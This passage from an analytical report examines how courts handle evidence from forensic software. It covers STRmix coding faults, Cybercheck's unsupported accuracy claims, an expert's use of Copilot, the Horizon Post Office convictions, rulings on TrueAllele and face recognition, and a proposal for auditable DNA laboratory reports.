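The developers now publish a log of faults that affect the reported ratio. STRmix's *Summary of miscodes* lists fifteen and was last updated in May 2024. One involved the starting number, or seed, for the program's random sampling. STRmix calculated it by multiplying the day, hour, minute and second. Between midnight and 1 a.m. the hour was zero, so the product was zero, and every calculation that started in that hour used the same seed. Two runs started in that hour to check each other would not have been independent.

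Another fault arose when a counter passed 2,147,483,647, the largest number it could hold. This usually produced an error message, but a run that finished could wrongly exclude a true contributor. The developers fixed the fault in one series of versions, then accidentally reintroduced it while making the code more efficient. A review of the corrected version would therefore not have shown that later versions worked correctly.

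The log gives an outsider much more information than New York's laboratory did. An expert who knows which version produced a ratio can look up that version's known faults and rerun the calculation on a corrected version. But the developers wrote the log, and their assurances that most effects were below a factor of ten are based largely on their own tests.

Correct code can also give a misleading answer if the analyst enters the wrong assumptions. Criminal Legal News' *Probabilistic Genotyping on Trial* describes United States v. Ortiz (2024), in which STRmix gave a likelihood ratio of 540 million for DNA on a gun. The analyst had assumed five contributors. Without relying on a fault in the code, a defence expert showed that there were good reasons to think the sample had six or more. Nobody had validated STRmix for that many, and the judge excluded the figure.

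### Cybercheck

DNA programs at least produce a figure with a known definition. Cybercheck, a tool the company Global Intelligence sold to police, produced reports that placed a suspect near a crime with a stated "accuracy". Its creator, Adam Mosher, said it used machine learning to search public online information. It combined names, email addresses, phone numbers and other identifiers into a "cyber profile" and reported when a device with that profile had contacted a wireless network near the scene. Police had used it in nearly 8,000 cases in 40 states, according to NCJA, a US criminal-justice association.

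Phillip Mendoza's case began with a fatal shooting in Akron, Ohio, in 2020. Two years later, Cybercheck reported that his profile had contacted two wireless devices near the scene. According to press reports collected by the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, the Cybercheck report claimed 93.13 percent accuracy but gave the wrong date. A later version corrected the date. If the software had detected Mendoza on the date first given, the corrected report had no basis, and if someone had mistyped the date, the process was less automatic than the company suggested.

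Defence lawyers tested these reports mainly by cross-examining Mosher and by trying to find what the reports cited. In another Akron case, Mosher put the accuracy at 98.2 percent. The defence's experts could not find the social media accounts cited in the report, and Mosher testified that nobody had peer-reviewed the software, according to a court filing quoted in the AI Incident Database. The filing does not show how he calculated the percentage. In Aurora, Colorado, detectives checked a report linking a homicide suspect to a particular router and found that the resident had no such router.

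According to the AI Incident Database, police asked how the tool could detect a connection to a wireless network, often years after it happened, and a company employee replied that there was "no specific single source of information". Without a source, nobody could check whether the connection had happened.

It is also unclear what the percentages measured. A figure of 98.2 percent might be the share of identifiers that belonged to the right person, or the share of reported locations that were correct. Neither would measure how often Cybercheck places an innocent person at a scene. The two decimal places in 93.13 percent are another reason for doubt. Measuring a rate near 93 percent to within a hundredth of a percentage point, with 95 percent confidence, would have required about 25 million cases with known answers.

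Cybercheck's claims would have been easy to test, unlike an error chance of one in 146 trillion. The company could have asked a few hundred volunteers to record where they had been, then checked how often its reports were right. If the reports gave the wrong place for 30 of 300 people, the company could not have claimed 98 percent accuracy.

Several prosecutions succeeded without the Cybercheck evidence. Prosecutors withdrew the report on Mendoza, who pleaded guilty in 2023 and received at least 15 years. In Texas, they withdrew a report on Sergio Cerna in the middle of a hearing. The report's claimed accuracy was 97.25 percent for a connection to a wireless printer. A court convicted him on other evidence, according to the AI Incident Database. Judges in New York and Ohio excluded Cybercheck evidence. In one New York murder case, state police cited the tool in the complaint against a suspect.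 *News 12 uncovers 'questionable' AI evidence used by state police* (Gomez, 2024) reports messages showing that an investigator knew prosecutors had concerns about it.

At Adarus Black's murder trial, Mosher told the jury that Cybercheck put Black's phone within a few feet of the shooting with more than 90 percent accuracy. Prosecutors had no direct evidence that Black was there, but he was convicted and sentenced to life. The Week's *Questions arise over the use of an AI crime-fighting tool*, citing *Business Insider*, reports that jurors later said they would not have convicted him without the Cybercheck report. People can be wrong about their own reasons, but these statements are more direct evidence of a figure's influence on real jurors than any mock trial provides, and they show that a figure doesn't have to be in the trillions to persuade jurors.

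### A damages figure checked with Copilot

In Matter of Weber, decided in 2024 by a New York court that handles estates and trusts, a beneficiary claimed that a trustee had cost a family trust money by keeping a property in the Bahamas instead of selling it and investing the proceeds. The beneficiary's expert calculated the loss and used Microsoft Copilot, a general-purpose chatbot, to cross-check the calculations. On the stand, he could not recall what he had typed into Copilot, name the sources it had used or explain how it reached its answer.

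The judge tried Copilot himself, asking it on three court computers for the value of $250,000 invested in a particular fund from the end of 2004 to January 2021. The answers were about $949,000, $948,000 and $951,000. He considered the differences small but thought any variation cast doubt on the tool's reliability as a source of evidence. He also asked Copilot whether its calculations were reliable enough for court, and it produced a reply recommending that experts verify them.

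The variation between Copilot's three answers is a weaker objection than it seems. They differ by about 0.3 percent, which would hardly matter in a damages claim, and TrueAllele and STRmix also give slightly different results from run to run. Even three identical answers could have been wrong, so a better test would have been to compare them with the correct figure, which anyone could calculate in a spreadsheet from the fund's published returns. Copilot's reply about its own reliability is not evidence either way, because a chatbot can give a confident or a modest answer whatever its actual error rate.

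The more serious problem was that the expert had not saved his prompts and the replies, so the other side could not check whether he had asked the right question or whether the tool had allowed for fees and taxes. The court rejected his damages figures, partly for reasons unrelated to Copilot. It also held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before offering it, so that the court can hold a hearing on whether to admit it.

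### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

In the UK Post Office cases, the courts received no error figure. Horizon was the accounting system that the Post Office began introducing in its branches in 1999. When Horizon showed a cash shortfall, the Post Office often accused the sub-postmaster who ran the branch of theft or false accounting. More than 900 people were convicted in cases that relied on Horizon data. Seema Misra went to prison in 2010, while pregnant, over an apparent shortfall of about £74,000.

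The Post Office and Fujitsu, the company that built Horizon, held the records that could have helped these defendants. Outsiders examined them thoroughly only after 555 sub-postmasters sued the Post Office. The sub-postmasters' expert went through thousands of internal fault reports. In 2019 the High Court ruled in Bates v Post Office that faults in Horizon could create false shortfalls and had done so, and that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely. In one fault, identified at a branch in Dalmellington, Scotland, the screen froze while someone was recording an £8,000 transfer of cash. Pressing the key again made Horizon record the transfer four times, which left the branch apparently £24,000 short.

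The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, and Parliament passed a law overturning hundreds more in 2024. These reversals took about twenty years from the first prosecutions, partly because of how English courts treated computer evidence.

Until 2000, a prosecutor in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on reform, thought this too hard to prove for complex systems. It reasoned that most computer errors were either obvious or caused by data-entry mistakes. Parliament repealed the requirement, and courts went back to presuming, under common law, that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary. If a defendant produced such evidence, the prosecution would have to prove that the computer was reliable. But a sub-postmaster could see only that the totals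 were wrong, and needed the supplier's fault records to show why.

The presumption also fails when prosecutors select the cases in which a computer's output looks suspicious. Suppose 99.99 percent of Horizon's monthly branch accounts had been correct. With 12,000 branches, it would still have produced about 14 false shortfalls a year. If thefts caused another 30, nearly a third of the shortfalls would have been computer errors.

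In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether and how to change the presumption in criminal cases that computers were working properly. It suggested focusing on evidence generated by software and leaving out everyday digital material such as text messages and photographs. Otherwise, prosecutors might have to prove that every phone in every case was working. The call for evidence closed that April and did not itself change the law.

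### How common such faults are

The people who examined these systems all had a reason to be suspicious, so their findings can't be used to estimate how many programs are faulty. Reviews that find nothing rarely make the news, and neither do most cases in which software corrects a human mistake. In one such case, reported by Criminal Legal News, Lydell Grant spent nearly a decade in prison for a killing in Houston after analysts could not exclude him as a source of the DNA under the victim's fingernails. TrueAllele did exclude him, and a database search then led to another man, who confessed.

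Two software experts for the defence in United States v. Ellis estimated the number of flaws in TrueAllele without seeing them. Heimdahl and Matthews (2020) wrote that software has on average six flaws per 1,000 lines of code, which would mean about 1,000 flaws in TrueAllele's 170,000 lines. Some flaws are likely in any program of that size. But the average comes from software in general, and many flaws would affect a menu or a printout without changing a likelihood ratio. A court therefore can't use the estimate to determine how many ratios are wrong, or by how much.

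Heimdahl and Matthews also observed that flaws in DNA programs and breathalysers often remained undiscovered until a court case led to a review of the code. This was true of FST, but laboratories using STRmix found at least two of its faults themselves, one of them by repeating calculations by hand. Code review and laboratory checks each miss some kinds of fault. A laboratory is likely to notice a ratio that contradicts the rest of its evidence, but is unlikely to notice a ratio of 13 million that should have been 500,000.

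The only actual error rates in these cases come from people rechecking a whole set of samples, and each rate covers one known fault in one laboratory's samples.

Reviewers could roughly estimate how many faults remain by having two teams examine the same code separately. If each team found ten faults and five were the same, each would have caught half of the faults the other found. That suggests each team finds about half of all the faults, so the code would contain about 20, including five that neither team noticed. The true number would be higher if some faults were hard for both teams to spot.

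## How judges have reasoned about the figures: rulings and surveys

In Anderson, police found the gun in the bedroom where the defendant was, in a bag with his identification and two loaded magazines. The state police laboratory could not say whether his DNA was on the gun, so investigators sent the laboratory's data to Cybergenetics, whose software produced the ratio of 11.5 trillion. After a two-day hearing that set Perlin against two defence experts, Judge Brann ruled that a jury could hear the figure. Anderson then pleaded guilty, so no jury heard it, but he kept the right to appeal the ruling. The Third Circuit upheld it in March 2026.

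Appeals courts give trial judges wide discretion on such questions. The Third Circuit considered whether Brann had abused that discretion, not whether the ratio was right.

### The five factors in Anderson

Bove first considered testability. Someone can mix DNA from known people, run the mixture through TrueAllele and count the mistakes, and he held that this factor favored the government simply because such tests are feasible. That standard is very easy to meet, since a program that failed every test would also be testable. He added that TrueAllele has been tested, citing 42 validation studies and the similar ratios from five other programs.

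Bove does not ask whether the studies used samples like the one from the gun. His opinion does not give the number of contributors to that sample, the amount of DNA in it, or Anderson's share. It mentions a study of mixtures with up to ten contributors, which he considers more complex than the mixture from the gun. But a three-person mixture can be harder to interpret than one with more contributors if one of the three left only a trace of DNA.

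The comparison with five other programs is the best evidence of whether the 11.5 trillion figure is correct. A program that squared every ratio before printing it would turn 3.4 million into about 11.5 trillion, but its false-positive rate would look normal. Five correct programs would all report about 3.4 million, which would expose the fault. However, Cybergenetics itself ran the comparison, which would not expose a mistake that all six programs shared.

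The defence had more to work with than lawyers in many such cases: TrueAllele's algorithm, a computer running the software, the data from the gun, about 27,000 other DNA profiles from a university laboratory, and a log of changes to the code, including bug fixes. It could have rerun the gun mixture with a different number of contributors, but Bove reports no such attempt. It could also have compared the mixture with the other profiles, a test large enough to catch a gross fault. If the profiles came from 27,000 different people and none gave a match figure as high as 11.5 trillion, the defence would have known with 95 percent confidence that such a false match happens less than once in 9,000 comparisons.

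The defence did not get the source code. The reason for reading source code is to find places where it departs from the algorithm. Bove overlooks this in writing that the code merely implements the algorithm, which the defence already had. The STRmix fault that gave every run after midnight the same random seed, for example, would not appear in any description of the mathematics. Bove also suggests that the defence could have compared the change log with other programs' public code, but those programs use different models, so a difference would not reveal a mistake in TrueAllele.

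His better argument is that tests on known mixtures will expose a fault that changes results, whatever its cause. That holds for common faults but is less reassuring for rare ones, such as the STRmix fault that affected one in 1,100 calculations in South Australia.

Bove answers the complaint that secrecy was unfair by saying that "Daubert is not a criminal discovery device". Other rules require prosecutors to disclose expert materials and anything favourable to the defence. But those duties mostly cover what the prosecution team possesses, and Cybergenetics, a private company, holds TrueAllele's code. Bove does not say whether the company counts as part of that team.

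He relied on the developer's testimony for error rates. Perlin gave a false-positive rate of 0.005 percent from the Virginia study, compared with 2 to 6 percent for analysts working by hand, and a chance of error of one in 146 trillion for Anderson's own result. Brann had recognised that the last figure was not an error rate for the method, but Bove lists it with the others without that qualification.

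Anderson's lawyers objected that these rates ignored operators' mistakes and coding faults. One of their experts cited an average for software of six errors per thousand lines of code, but Bove dismissed this as speculation because nobody had connected the average to Anderson's ratio. That connection is hard to make without the code. However, the same expert had seen TrueAllele's code in Ellis, under a protective order, and the defence never asked for permission to use what he had learned there. He had wanted more access in Ellis than he received, so his silence is only weak evidence that the code is sound.

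Two bodies had published guidance for validating such programs, one in 2015 and one in 2020. The government's evidence that TrueAllele met the 2020 standard was a summary by Cybergenetics. The defence disputed parts of the summary, and Bove left that dispute for cross-examination at trial.

Bove also gave little weight to the objection that Perlin had helped write seven of the eight peer-reviewed studies among the 42, because anonymous independent scientists had reviewed the papers. But journal reviewers normally assess a manuscript without preparing new mixtures or rerunning the program, so their approval is no substitute for the independent testing that PCAST had asked for in 2016.

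The last factor is general acceptance. Perlin testified that about 400 organisations had used TrueAllele over more than 25 years, that courts had admitted it in 37 cases, and that more than 250 defence teams had used it. The use by defence teams is the most persuasive evidence here, since they have no interest in a program that favours prosecutors.

Anderson's experts said that computer scientists and software engineers did not accept the program. Bove held that their opinion was irrelevant, because earlier Third Circuit cases had defined the relevant community as "forensic identification" or "forensic geneticists". He added that the defence's argument had no natural limit, since nearly every science now uses software.

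If the community is so narrow that it consists mainly of people who use a method for a living, it will almost always accept the method. A court could include other fields, but only those whose knowledge bears on a step that can change the result. For example, a geneticist can judge whether the model of peak heights is realistic, but may not be able to tell whether 170,000 lines of code implement it correctly. The court would need software engineers' opinions on that code, but not on an average calculated in a spreadsheet.

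### The case for the ruling

Bove's conclusion is easier to defend than some of his reasons. The government had to show only that the method was more likely than not to be reliable, and it offered dozens of studies and a cross-check by five other programs. The defence had the means to look for a wrong answer, but the opinion doesn't describe the defence finding one. If courts excluded every program that might contain an unknown fault, they would exclude nearly all software, and prosecutors would have to use manual methods instead. The Virginia laboratory's re-examinations suggest that those methods can produce worse errors.

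*How Courts Decide When Computer DNA Evidence is Reliable*, an article in Forensic Magazine that presents the developer's side, calls the decision "a model Daubert ruling". The ruling is careful on whether a jury may hear TrueAllele evidence, but it gives much weaker support for the figure of 11.5 trillion, because none of the five factors requires a court to check whether a ratio of that size is calibrated. Bove left the alleged flaws to cross-examination, which does not take place if the defendant pleads guilty.

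### Other courts that admitted the figures

In Gissantaner (2021), the Sixth Circuit reversed a trial judge who had excluded a STRmix result. The likelihood ratio was 49 million, but the software attributed only about 7 percent of the DNA on a gun to the defendant, well under the 20 percent minimum that PCAST had accepted. Bove agrees with nearly all of the decision and quotes its view that publication in a peer-reviewed journal typically satisfies the peer-review factor.

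In Wakefield (2022), New York's highest court applied the Frye test, found TrueAllele generally accepted and rejected the defendant's demand for the source code. It also rejected his argument that the code was in effect a witness against him and that he had a constitutional right to confront it. Perlin had testified, and the defence could question him instead.

In Napoleon, an Oklahoma case, such evidence met little opposition. In 2017 a man stabbed a woman in the neck outside a Tulsa hospital. One hospital employee identified Patrick Napoleon as the attacker, and another identified him as a man she had seen putting things in a bin nearby. The police laboratory could neither include nor exclude him as a source of the DNA on a sock and a pair of trousers. After his first trial ended in a mistrial, the state paid a private company, Sorenson Forensics, to analyse the data with a program called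 BulletProof. KJRH, a Tulsa television station, reported ratios of roughly 32 trillion for the sock and 1.18 quadrillion for the trousers. The second jury convicted him, and he received 65 years.

In *Patrick Marquise Napoleon v. The State of Oklahoma*, Sorenson's chief executive was the only witness at the hearing on whether BulletProof was reliable. He testified that BulletProof used the algorithms of EuroForMix, whose code anyone could download. According to Rowland, the defence hardly challenged him. That testimony defeated the complaint about secret code, and Oklahoma's highest criminal court upheld the conviction in December 2025.

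Open code helps a defendant only if someone examines it. Napoleon's lawyer looked for an expert and told the court in 2022 that the expert could not prepare a report "without more information and more time". No expert testified for Napoleon. Rowland inferred that the lawyer had made a strategic choice, probably because the expert had nothing favourable to say. The lawyer's explanation suggests instead that the expert never finished the work.

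Rowland's answer to the claim of contamination is also incomplete. Jurors at the first trial had handled the clothes without gloves, and Napoleon argued that they might have transferred his DNA from his other clothes to the sock and trousers. The company's witness replied that the software accounts for DNA from additional people, but that does not address the transfer of Napoleon's own DNA. If jurors had moved his DNA to the sock, a high ratio would be correct but would not show who wore the sock. Rowland writes that the program analysed raw data from the earlier mixtures. If the police laboratory produced those data before the first trial, the jurors could not have affected them, which would be a simpler answer to Napoleon's claim.

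### Disputes over source code and face-recognition records

A New Jersey appeals court took the opposite view of TrueAllele's code in 2021. Jersey City officers had seen two men fire into a crowd and found a revolver and a ski mask along the route Corey Pickett had taken as he fled. TrueAllele linked him to DNA on both. Perlin testified for two days at a Frye hearing, and the defence asked for the source code before cross-examining him.

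In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the New Jersey Appellate Division ordered disclosure of the program's code under a protective order, which would keep it from competitors. A defendant must first show a "particularized need". The trial judge should consider whether the request has a rational basis, including expert support; how specific it is; how to protect the company's secrets; and anything else particular to the case. The court also counted computer science among the relevant fields because the program combines several disciplines.

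The legal test explains part of the difference from Anderson, because the question of whose acceptance counts matters more under Frye than under Daubert. But the courts also disagreed about what a judge needs to know. The New Jersey Appellate Division thought a judge could not make an informed decision about reliability unless the defence's expert could check that the software worked as intended. Bove thought it was enough that the defence could run tests.

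The New Jersey court supported its view with two examples that it overstated. It wrote that a 2017 review of FST's code had shown the program to be unreliable and forced the laboratory to abandon it. But the laboratory had already switched to STRmix by January 2017, and in later tests the undisclosed step changed few results. The court also wrote that analysts found STRmix's faults in 2015 after the developers were forced to reveal their code. The developers say that the Queensland health department raised the problem in December 2014, without any court order. STRmix (2021) complained within two weeks of the ruling that several briefs in the case had described its software inaccurately.

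Still, FST supports the court's main point. The defence learned that the program was silently dropping DNA locations only because reviewers read the code. The court was also right to be suspicious of the precedents. Criminal Legal News reports that the New Jersey judges traced many refusals to disclose code to Foley, a 2012 Pennsylvania case. The judges in Foley accepted Perlin's assertion that validation studies were the best test. Later courts repeated this without further scrutiny, and the New Jersey judges called the result a "house of cards". Foley is one of the cases that Bove cites.

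An appeals court in the same state then extended the idea to face recognition. Police had charged Francisco Arteaga with the armed robbery of a phone shop in 2019 after software matched his mugshot to grainy surveillance footage. According to Route Fifty's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency* (2024), there was little other evidence, and Arteaga said he had never been to New Jersey. Mawla (2023), writing for the court, reversed an order denying Arteaga information about the face-recognition search.

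Arteaga had asked for thirteen items, including the software's name, version and source code; its error rates and how they were measured; the photograph police submitted and any edits to it; the full list of candidates with their ranks and scores; the size of the database; and the analyst's notes and training. Together, the items would let an expert repeat the search and see how closely the other candidates matched.

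New Jersey's Supreme Court has since narrowed that decision. In *State v. Tybear Miles*, Fasciale (2026) describes a murder investigation in which police ran an Instagram photograph through a face-recognition program. An officer recorded a "positive match" for Miles. The prosecution later produced results from what seem to be two searches, each with ten candidates. Images of Miles took the first five places in one search, and he came eighth in the other. The state police had no record of a request in the case, so it was unclear where the results had come from.

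A biometrics expert, Michael King, told the court in a brief that such programs find only similarities, not matches. Their scores depend on the algorithm and do not express statistical confidence in the usual sense. Investigators may also set a low threshold so that the list of candidates is always full. The officer's "positive match" is therefore hard to reconcile with a candidate ranked eighth on such a list.

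The court held that prosecutors must disclose which tools the police used and how they used them, including the original and edited photographs. It called this the minimum for a fair trial in most cases. But it declined to treat the thirteen items as an automatic checklist and reversed the order to produce the source code, at least for now. Miles's lawyer had said he did not know whether the code would help. Fasciale, who had also written the Pickett opinion, applied the same requirement of particularized need.

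That order of priorities is sensible for a face search. The candidate list would show the defence that seven faces scored higher than Miles in one search, and each may suggest another suspect. The code would be less informative, because much of a modern face-recognition program's behaviour comes from numbers set during training, not from instructions a reviewer can read.

### Rulings about a particular sample or laboratory

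In Russell (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that a trial judge had erred by admitting STRmix evidence without a Daubert hearing and that the error was not harmless. It relied largely on a draft of NIST's review of DNA mixture methods. Bove declined to follow the decision, which is not binding even within the Ninth Circuit. He pointed out that the final review dropped a statement that complex mixtures with little DNA lacked established criteria. NIST kept its other criticism, that there is too little public data for an outside assessment, but Bove replied that Daubert does not require one and that peer review had taken place.

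The judge in Johnston (2025) looked more closely at the sample. According to NACDL's summary of the ruling, the government had also failed to give the laboratory facts it needed, in a case where six biological relatives had used the comforter. The government appealed to the Second Circuit.

The Legal Aid Society's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025), filed jointly with two associations of defence lawyers in that appeal, focuses on the choice of hypotheses. The analyst had not limited the alternatives to the few people likely to have touched the comforter. A person who never touched an item can get a high ratio if a relative did and the program compares that person only with strangers.

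The ratio can be enormously different if the alternative source of the DNA is a sibling rather than a stranger. In a simplified example, a clean trace from one person is compared with a suspect's DNA at ten locations. At each location, the suspect has two different variants, each with a frequency of 10 percent. A stranger has a 2 percent chance of having the same pair at one location. A full sibling has a chance of about 30 percent, because siblings inherit their DNA from the same parents. Over ten locations, the ratio is about 98 quadrillion if the alternative is a stranger and about 140,000 if it is a sibling.

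The groups also argue that a ratio about who left the DNA cannot show how or when it got there, which is a serious limitation when people share a home. They represent defendants, so they have an interest in the outcome. But they quote Tim Kalafut, a DNA expert who testified at the hearing, as saying that a likelihood ratio is meaningful only if the analyst considers the relevant facts of the case.

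Anderson and Johnston are compatible. In Anderson, the Third Circuit considered whether TrueAllele's method was reliable in general, while the judge in Johnston considered whether one laboratory could apply such a method to one unusually difficult item. Rule 702 requires both a reliable method and its reliable application to the facts. A defendant who challenges how the method was applied has a more specific argument than one who cites the average number of faults in software. That argument succeeded in Ortiz, where the mixture may have contained more people than anyone had validated STRmix for.

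### Fingerprints under review again

In *State v. French G. Lee*, Rabner (2026) describes what can happen when courts rely on earlier rulings for too long. A database search linked Lee to five prints from a burgled restaurant. An examiner reported between 18 and 34 matching points for each print and concluded that all five were his. The field has no agreed number of points for an identification, though these counts sound precise. The prints were the only evidence tying Lee to the burglaries.

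Lee's lawyer cited two national scientific reviews, from 2009 and 2016, to challenge the method. The trial judge admitted the evidence without a hearing, noting that New Jersey courts had accepted fingerprints for over a century and that several federal courts had approved the method. In June 2026 the state's Supreme Court held that this past acceptance was not enough. It appointed a special adjudicator to hear experts and report on whether the evidence is reliable and what limits it might need. The court expressed no view on either question and left the conviction in place in the meantime.

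The Third Circuit decided Mitchell, one of the approving federal cases, in 2004. Rabner observes that this was before both reviews, so the judges could not have known about the error rates that PCAST highlighted in 2016. Drawing on two studies of examiners' decisions, PCAST reported that the false-positive rate could be as high as one in 306 in one study and one in 18 in the other. These figures are upper limits that allow for chance, not best estimates, and PCAST still considered the method valid in principle.

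In Anderson, Bove relies on Mitchell for all five factors. Much of what he takes from it is legal reasoning about what Daubert requires, which new studies of fingerprints don't affect. But he also borrows Mitchell's conclusion that the ways of estimating the error rate "all suggest that it is very low". That conclusion was about fingerprints, so it isn't evidence about TrueAllele, and later research suggests it was too optimistic even for fingerprints.

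### How judges and analysts explain the numbers

Courts on both sides of the source-code dispute have misdescribed the statistics. Besides his slip about a "positive" ratio, Bove repeats Gissantaner's statement that, even without considering other evidence, "it would be unusual" if the sample contained no DNA from the defendant. This describes the probability that the defendant contributed DNA, which nobody can derive from a likelihood ratio alone.

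The mistake hardly matters when the ratio is 11.5 trillion, but it does matter for the ratio of 49 million in Gissantaner itself. If a suspect starts as one of eight billion people, that ratio leaves odds of about 163 to 1 against his being a contributor. A real suspect's prior odds of being a contributor are higher than one in eight billion, but only because of the other evidence, which the sentence excludes.

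The New Jersey Appellate Division, which sided with the defendant, made a plainer mistake. In a footnote, it described the random match probability as the chance that the DNA came from someone else, which is the prosecutor's fallacy. Evidently, judges can misread the software's output even when they are sceptical of the software. The press misreads these figures too. KJRH, for example, reported that the sock was "roughly 32 trillion times more likely to be Napoleon".

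*Asking the Gatekeepers* (2001), the best-known survey of judges, suggests that such confusion was once common. Gatowski and colleagues interviewed 400 US state judges about the Daubert factors. The judges overwhelmingly supported their role in screening expert evidence, but only 4 percent showed a clear understanding of error rates and 5 percent of falsifiability, the idea that a scientific claim must be open to disproof. These percentages depend on what the researchers counted as a clear answer, and a judge who explains a concept poorly on the telephone may still apply it well after hearing experts and reading briefs. The survey is 25 years old, and many judges have had training since. It didn't measure how many judges today would misread a likelihood ratio, though the two opinions above show that some still do.

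The people who run the software do not always describe its role consistently either. In *Is your accuser me, or is it the software?* (2024), Pullen-Blasnik, Eyal and Weissenbach used interviews and records of admissibility hearings to study a forensic laboratory that had introduced probabilistic genotyping. Analysts alternated between describing the program as merely a tool that supported their own judgement and describing it as statistical backing they could not do without.

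Both accounts can be true, since an analyst chooses the number of contributors and the program calculates the ratio. But switching between them can leave a defendant with nobody to question, because the code seems unimportant if the conclusion is the analyst's, and the analyst cannot explain how the conclusion was reached if it is the program's. In Wakefield the developer testified, which avoided the problem, but developers will not be able to testify in most trials that use their programs. The study covers one laboratory and hearings in which analysts expected a challenge, so it does not show how often jurors hear these shifting accounts.

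### What a count of admissions measures

Cybergenetics' *Appellate Decisions* (2026) states that judges have admitted TrueAllele more than fifty times, in seventeen states and five federal districts, and that higher courts have upheld its reliability in all nine appeals. In slides from 2025, Cybergenetics reports 49 wins in 51 challenges. That 96 percent is how often the lawyers who offered TrueAllele succeeded, not a measure of the software's performance.

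A court that admits a ratio decides whether the method is probably reliable or generally accepted, not whether the ratio was correct. An appeals court may decide only that the trial judge's view was reasonable. The total also depends on which rulings are counted. Pickett, which the state lost, cannot be among the nine appeals because that court ruled on disclosure, not on whether a jury could hear the evidence. A count of rulings also leaves out cases in which prosecutors decided not to offer a weak result.

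The rulings are also not independent. Suppose one judge holds a thorough hearing on a program and 48 others cite her decision and the same studies. The developer can list 49 admissions, but only one court has examined the evidence closely. If the studies contain a mistake, all 49 rulings rely on it. Rabner quotes the legal scholar Brandon Garrett, who found that many judges since 1993 had admitted fingerprint evidence by relying on precedent or treating its reliability as common knowledge.

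Rulings are better evidence of what persuades judges. Judges who admitted DNA software gave weight to the existence of tests, to publication and to earlier decisions, but seldom asked how the program had performed on samples like the one before them. But judges write opinions to justify a result, and the reasons they state may not be the ones that moved them. For example, the risk score may have influenced the judge in Loomis, who said it had made no difference.

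Rulings are even less informative about jurors. Napoleon's first trial, without a ratio, ended in a mistrial, and his second, with ratios in the trillions, ended in a conviction. The software may not explain the difference, because he also called a different alibi witness the second time. Prosecutors used the first witness's testimony, which placed Napoleon somewhere else, to suggest that the new alibi was false.

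## Making a reported probability auditable: software design, disclosure and rules

A laboratory could state in its report how its software performs on samples like the evidence, without waiting for a judge to ask. Its validation study should already contain much of the data needed for this.

### What to put in the report

A likelihood ratio often reaches court as a single number. That number might have been different if the analyst had run the program again, assumed a different number of contributors, or considered the defendant's brother as the alternative source of the DNA instead of a stranger. Running the program again is the least informative check, because it shows only how much the result varies due to randomness in the program's search. Ten runs could all give ratios between 30 and 55 billion even if they all assumed the same wrong number of contributors. A laboratory that reported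 only this range would make the figure look more reliable than it is.

The laboratory should therefore also rerun the program with the disputable choices changed, and list each result separately. Merging the results into one interval would hide which choice matters. If the suspect has no brother, for example, the parties can ignore the ratio for a brother and keep the others. A list also partly avoids the difficulty with Lund and Iyer's proposal, because nobody has to decide which models are reasonable before the report is issued. The laboratory still decides what to list, so the other side should be able to request further runs.

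None of these runs shows whether the ratio is right. To show that, the report needs results from test mixtures with the same number of people as the evidence, a similar amount of DNA and a similarly small share from the person in question. The table uses an invented case and invented figures to show how one report might change.

| Item | Usual report | Auditable report |
|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses | Mr Smith and two unknown people, or three unknown people | The same, with a statement that the calculation treats the unknown people as unrelated to him |
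| Likelihood ratio | 40 billion | At least 18,000 according to tests on similar samples; the program's figure of 40 billion goes beyond what those tests can confirm |
| Repeat runs | Nothing | 31 to 52 billion in ten runs |
| Other choices | Nothing | 900 million with four contributors; 70 billion with a lower cutoff for peaks; 6,000 if the alternative is his brother |
| Tests on similar samples | "The laboratory has validated the software" | 200 mixtures; 90 percent of contributors had a ratio of a million or more, as did none of 60,000 non-contributors |
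| Handling errors | Nothing | No false match in 900 blind tests, so the rate is probably below one in 300 |
| Limits | Nothing | The ratio does not show how or when the DNA reached the knife |
| Record | Name of the program | Version, settings and data files, available to the defence |

The figure of 18,000 comes from counting, not from the program's model. After 60,000 independent comparisons without an error, the laboratory can be 95 percent confident that fewer than one non-contributor in 20,000 would get a ratio of a million or more. Since 90 percent of contributors do, such a result is more probable for a contributor than for an unrelated non-contributor by a factor of at least

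0.9 / (1/20,000) = 18,000

The laboratory has to choose the threshold of a million before it sees the case, or it could pick whichever value gave the most impressive answer. The comparisons also reuse the same 200 mixtures. If the program tends to fail on all the comparisons that use a particular mixture, the tests rule out only failure rates above about 1.5 percent, and the supported ratio would be much lower than 18,000.

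A prosecutor could fairly object that the lower figure discards information. If the model is even roughly right, a ratio of 40 billion is stronger evidence than a ratio of one million, and geneticists have other grounds for multiplying results across locations. The loss matters most when there is little other evidence. If any of 10,000 people could have left the DNA, a ratio of 18,000 gives a probability of about 64 percent that the defendant did, while a ratio of 40 billion makes it nearly certain. It therefore makes sense to print the larger figure too, labeled as an extrapolation.

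The blind tests set a tighter limit than either figure. If handling errors produced a false match for one in 300 people who were not the source, the match would support a likelihood ratio of only about 300, whatever the program reported. To support a higher figure, a laboratory could test a second swab or take more blind tests.

A risk score could be reported in the same format: "Of 600 released defendants with this score, 30 percent missed court or were arrested again. Judges detained another 400 with this score, and nobody knows what they would have done if released."

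### A standard that laboratories can meet without setting limits

A laboratory can keep its reported results within the range its tests covered only if someone has defined that range. Under ASB 018, a 2020 US standard for validating DNA software, laboratories are expected to set such limits. Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026), in *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, compared the standard's aims with five validation reports on STRmix from four US laboratories. On a generous reading, all five reports complied with the standard, but in none of them had the laboratory used the errors it found to set limits on the software's use.

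The wording of the standard allows this. It requires laboratories to "address" or "consider" certain matters, which they can do with little or no testing. Test samples must represent the laboratory's intended casework, but the laboratory doesn't have to state what that casework is, and none of the four did.

The standard also treats the software's performance and the analyst's input separately, so a laboratory can test one without the other. Two of the reports describe tests in which the laboratory gave STRmix the true number of contributors. New York City's laboratory instead used its analysts' estimates, which were too low for 25 of 40 five-person samples, and the program then wrongly excluded some true contributors. The laboratory wrote that a trained analyst would notice odd intermediate results and rerun the program correctly, but it did not test whether analysts do this.

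Jin and colleagues found other gaps. Only two of the five reports describe mixtures made specifically to include relatives. In Colorado, the laboratory's quality director wrote in a memo that ESR, one of STRmix's developers, submitted the summary and data for the validation. If the developer's staff did the analysis, the study shows how well they use STRmix, and Colorado's analysts may perform differently.

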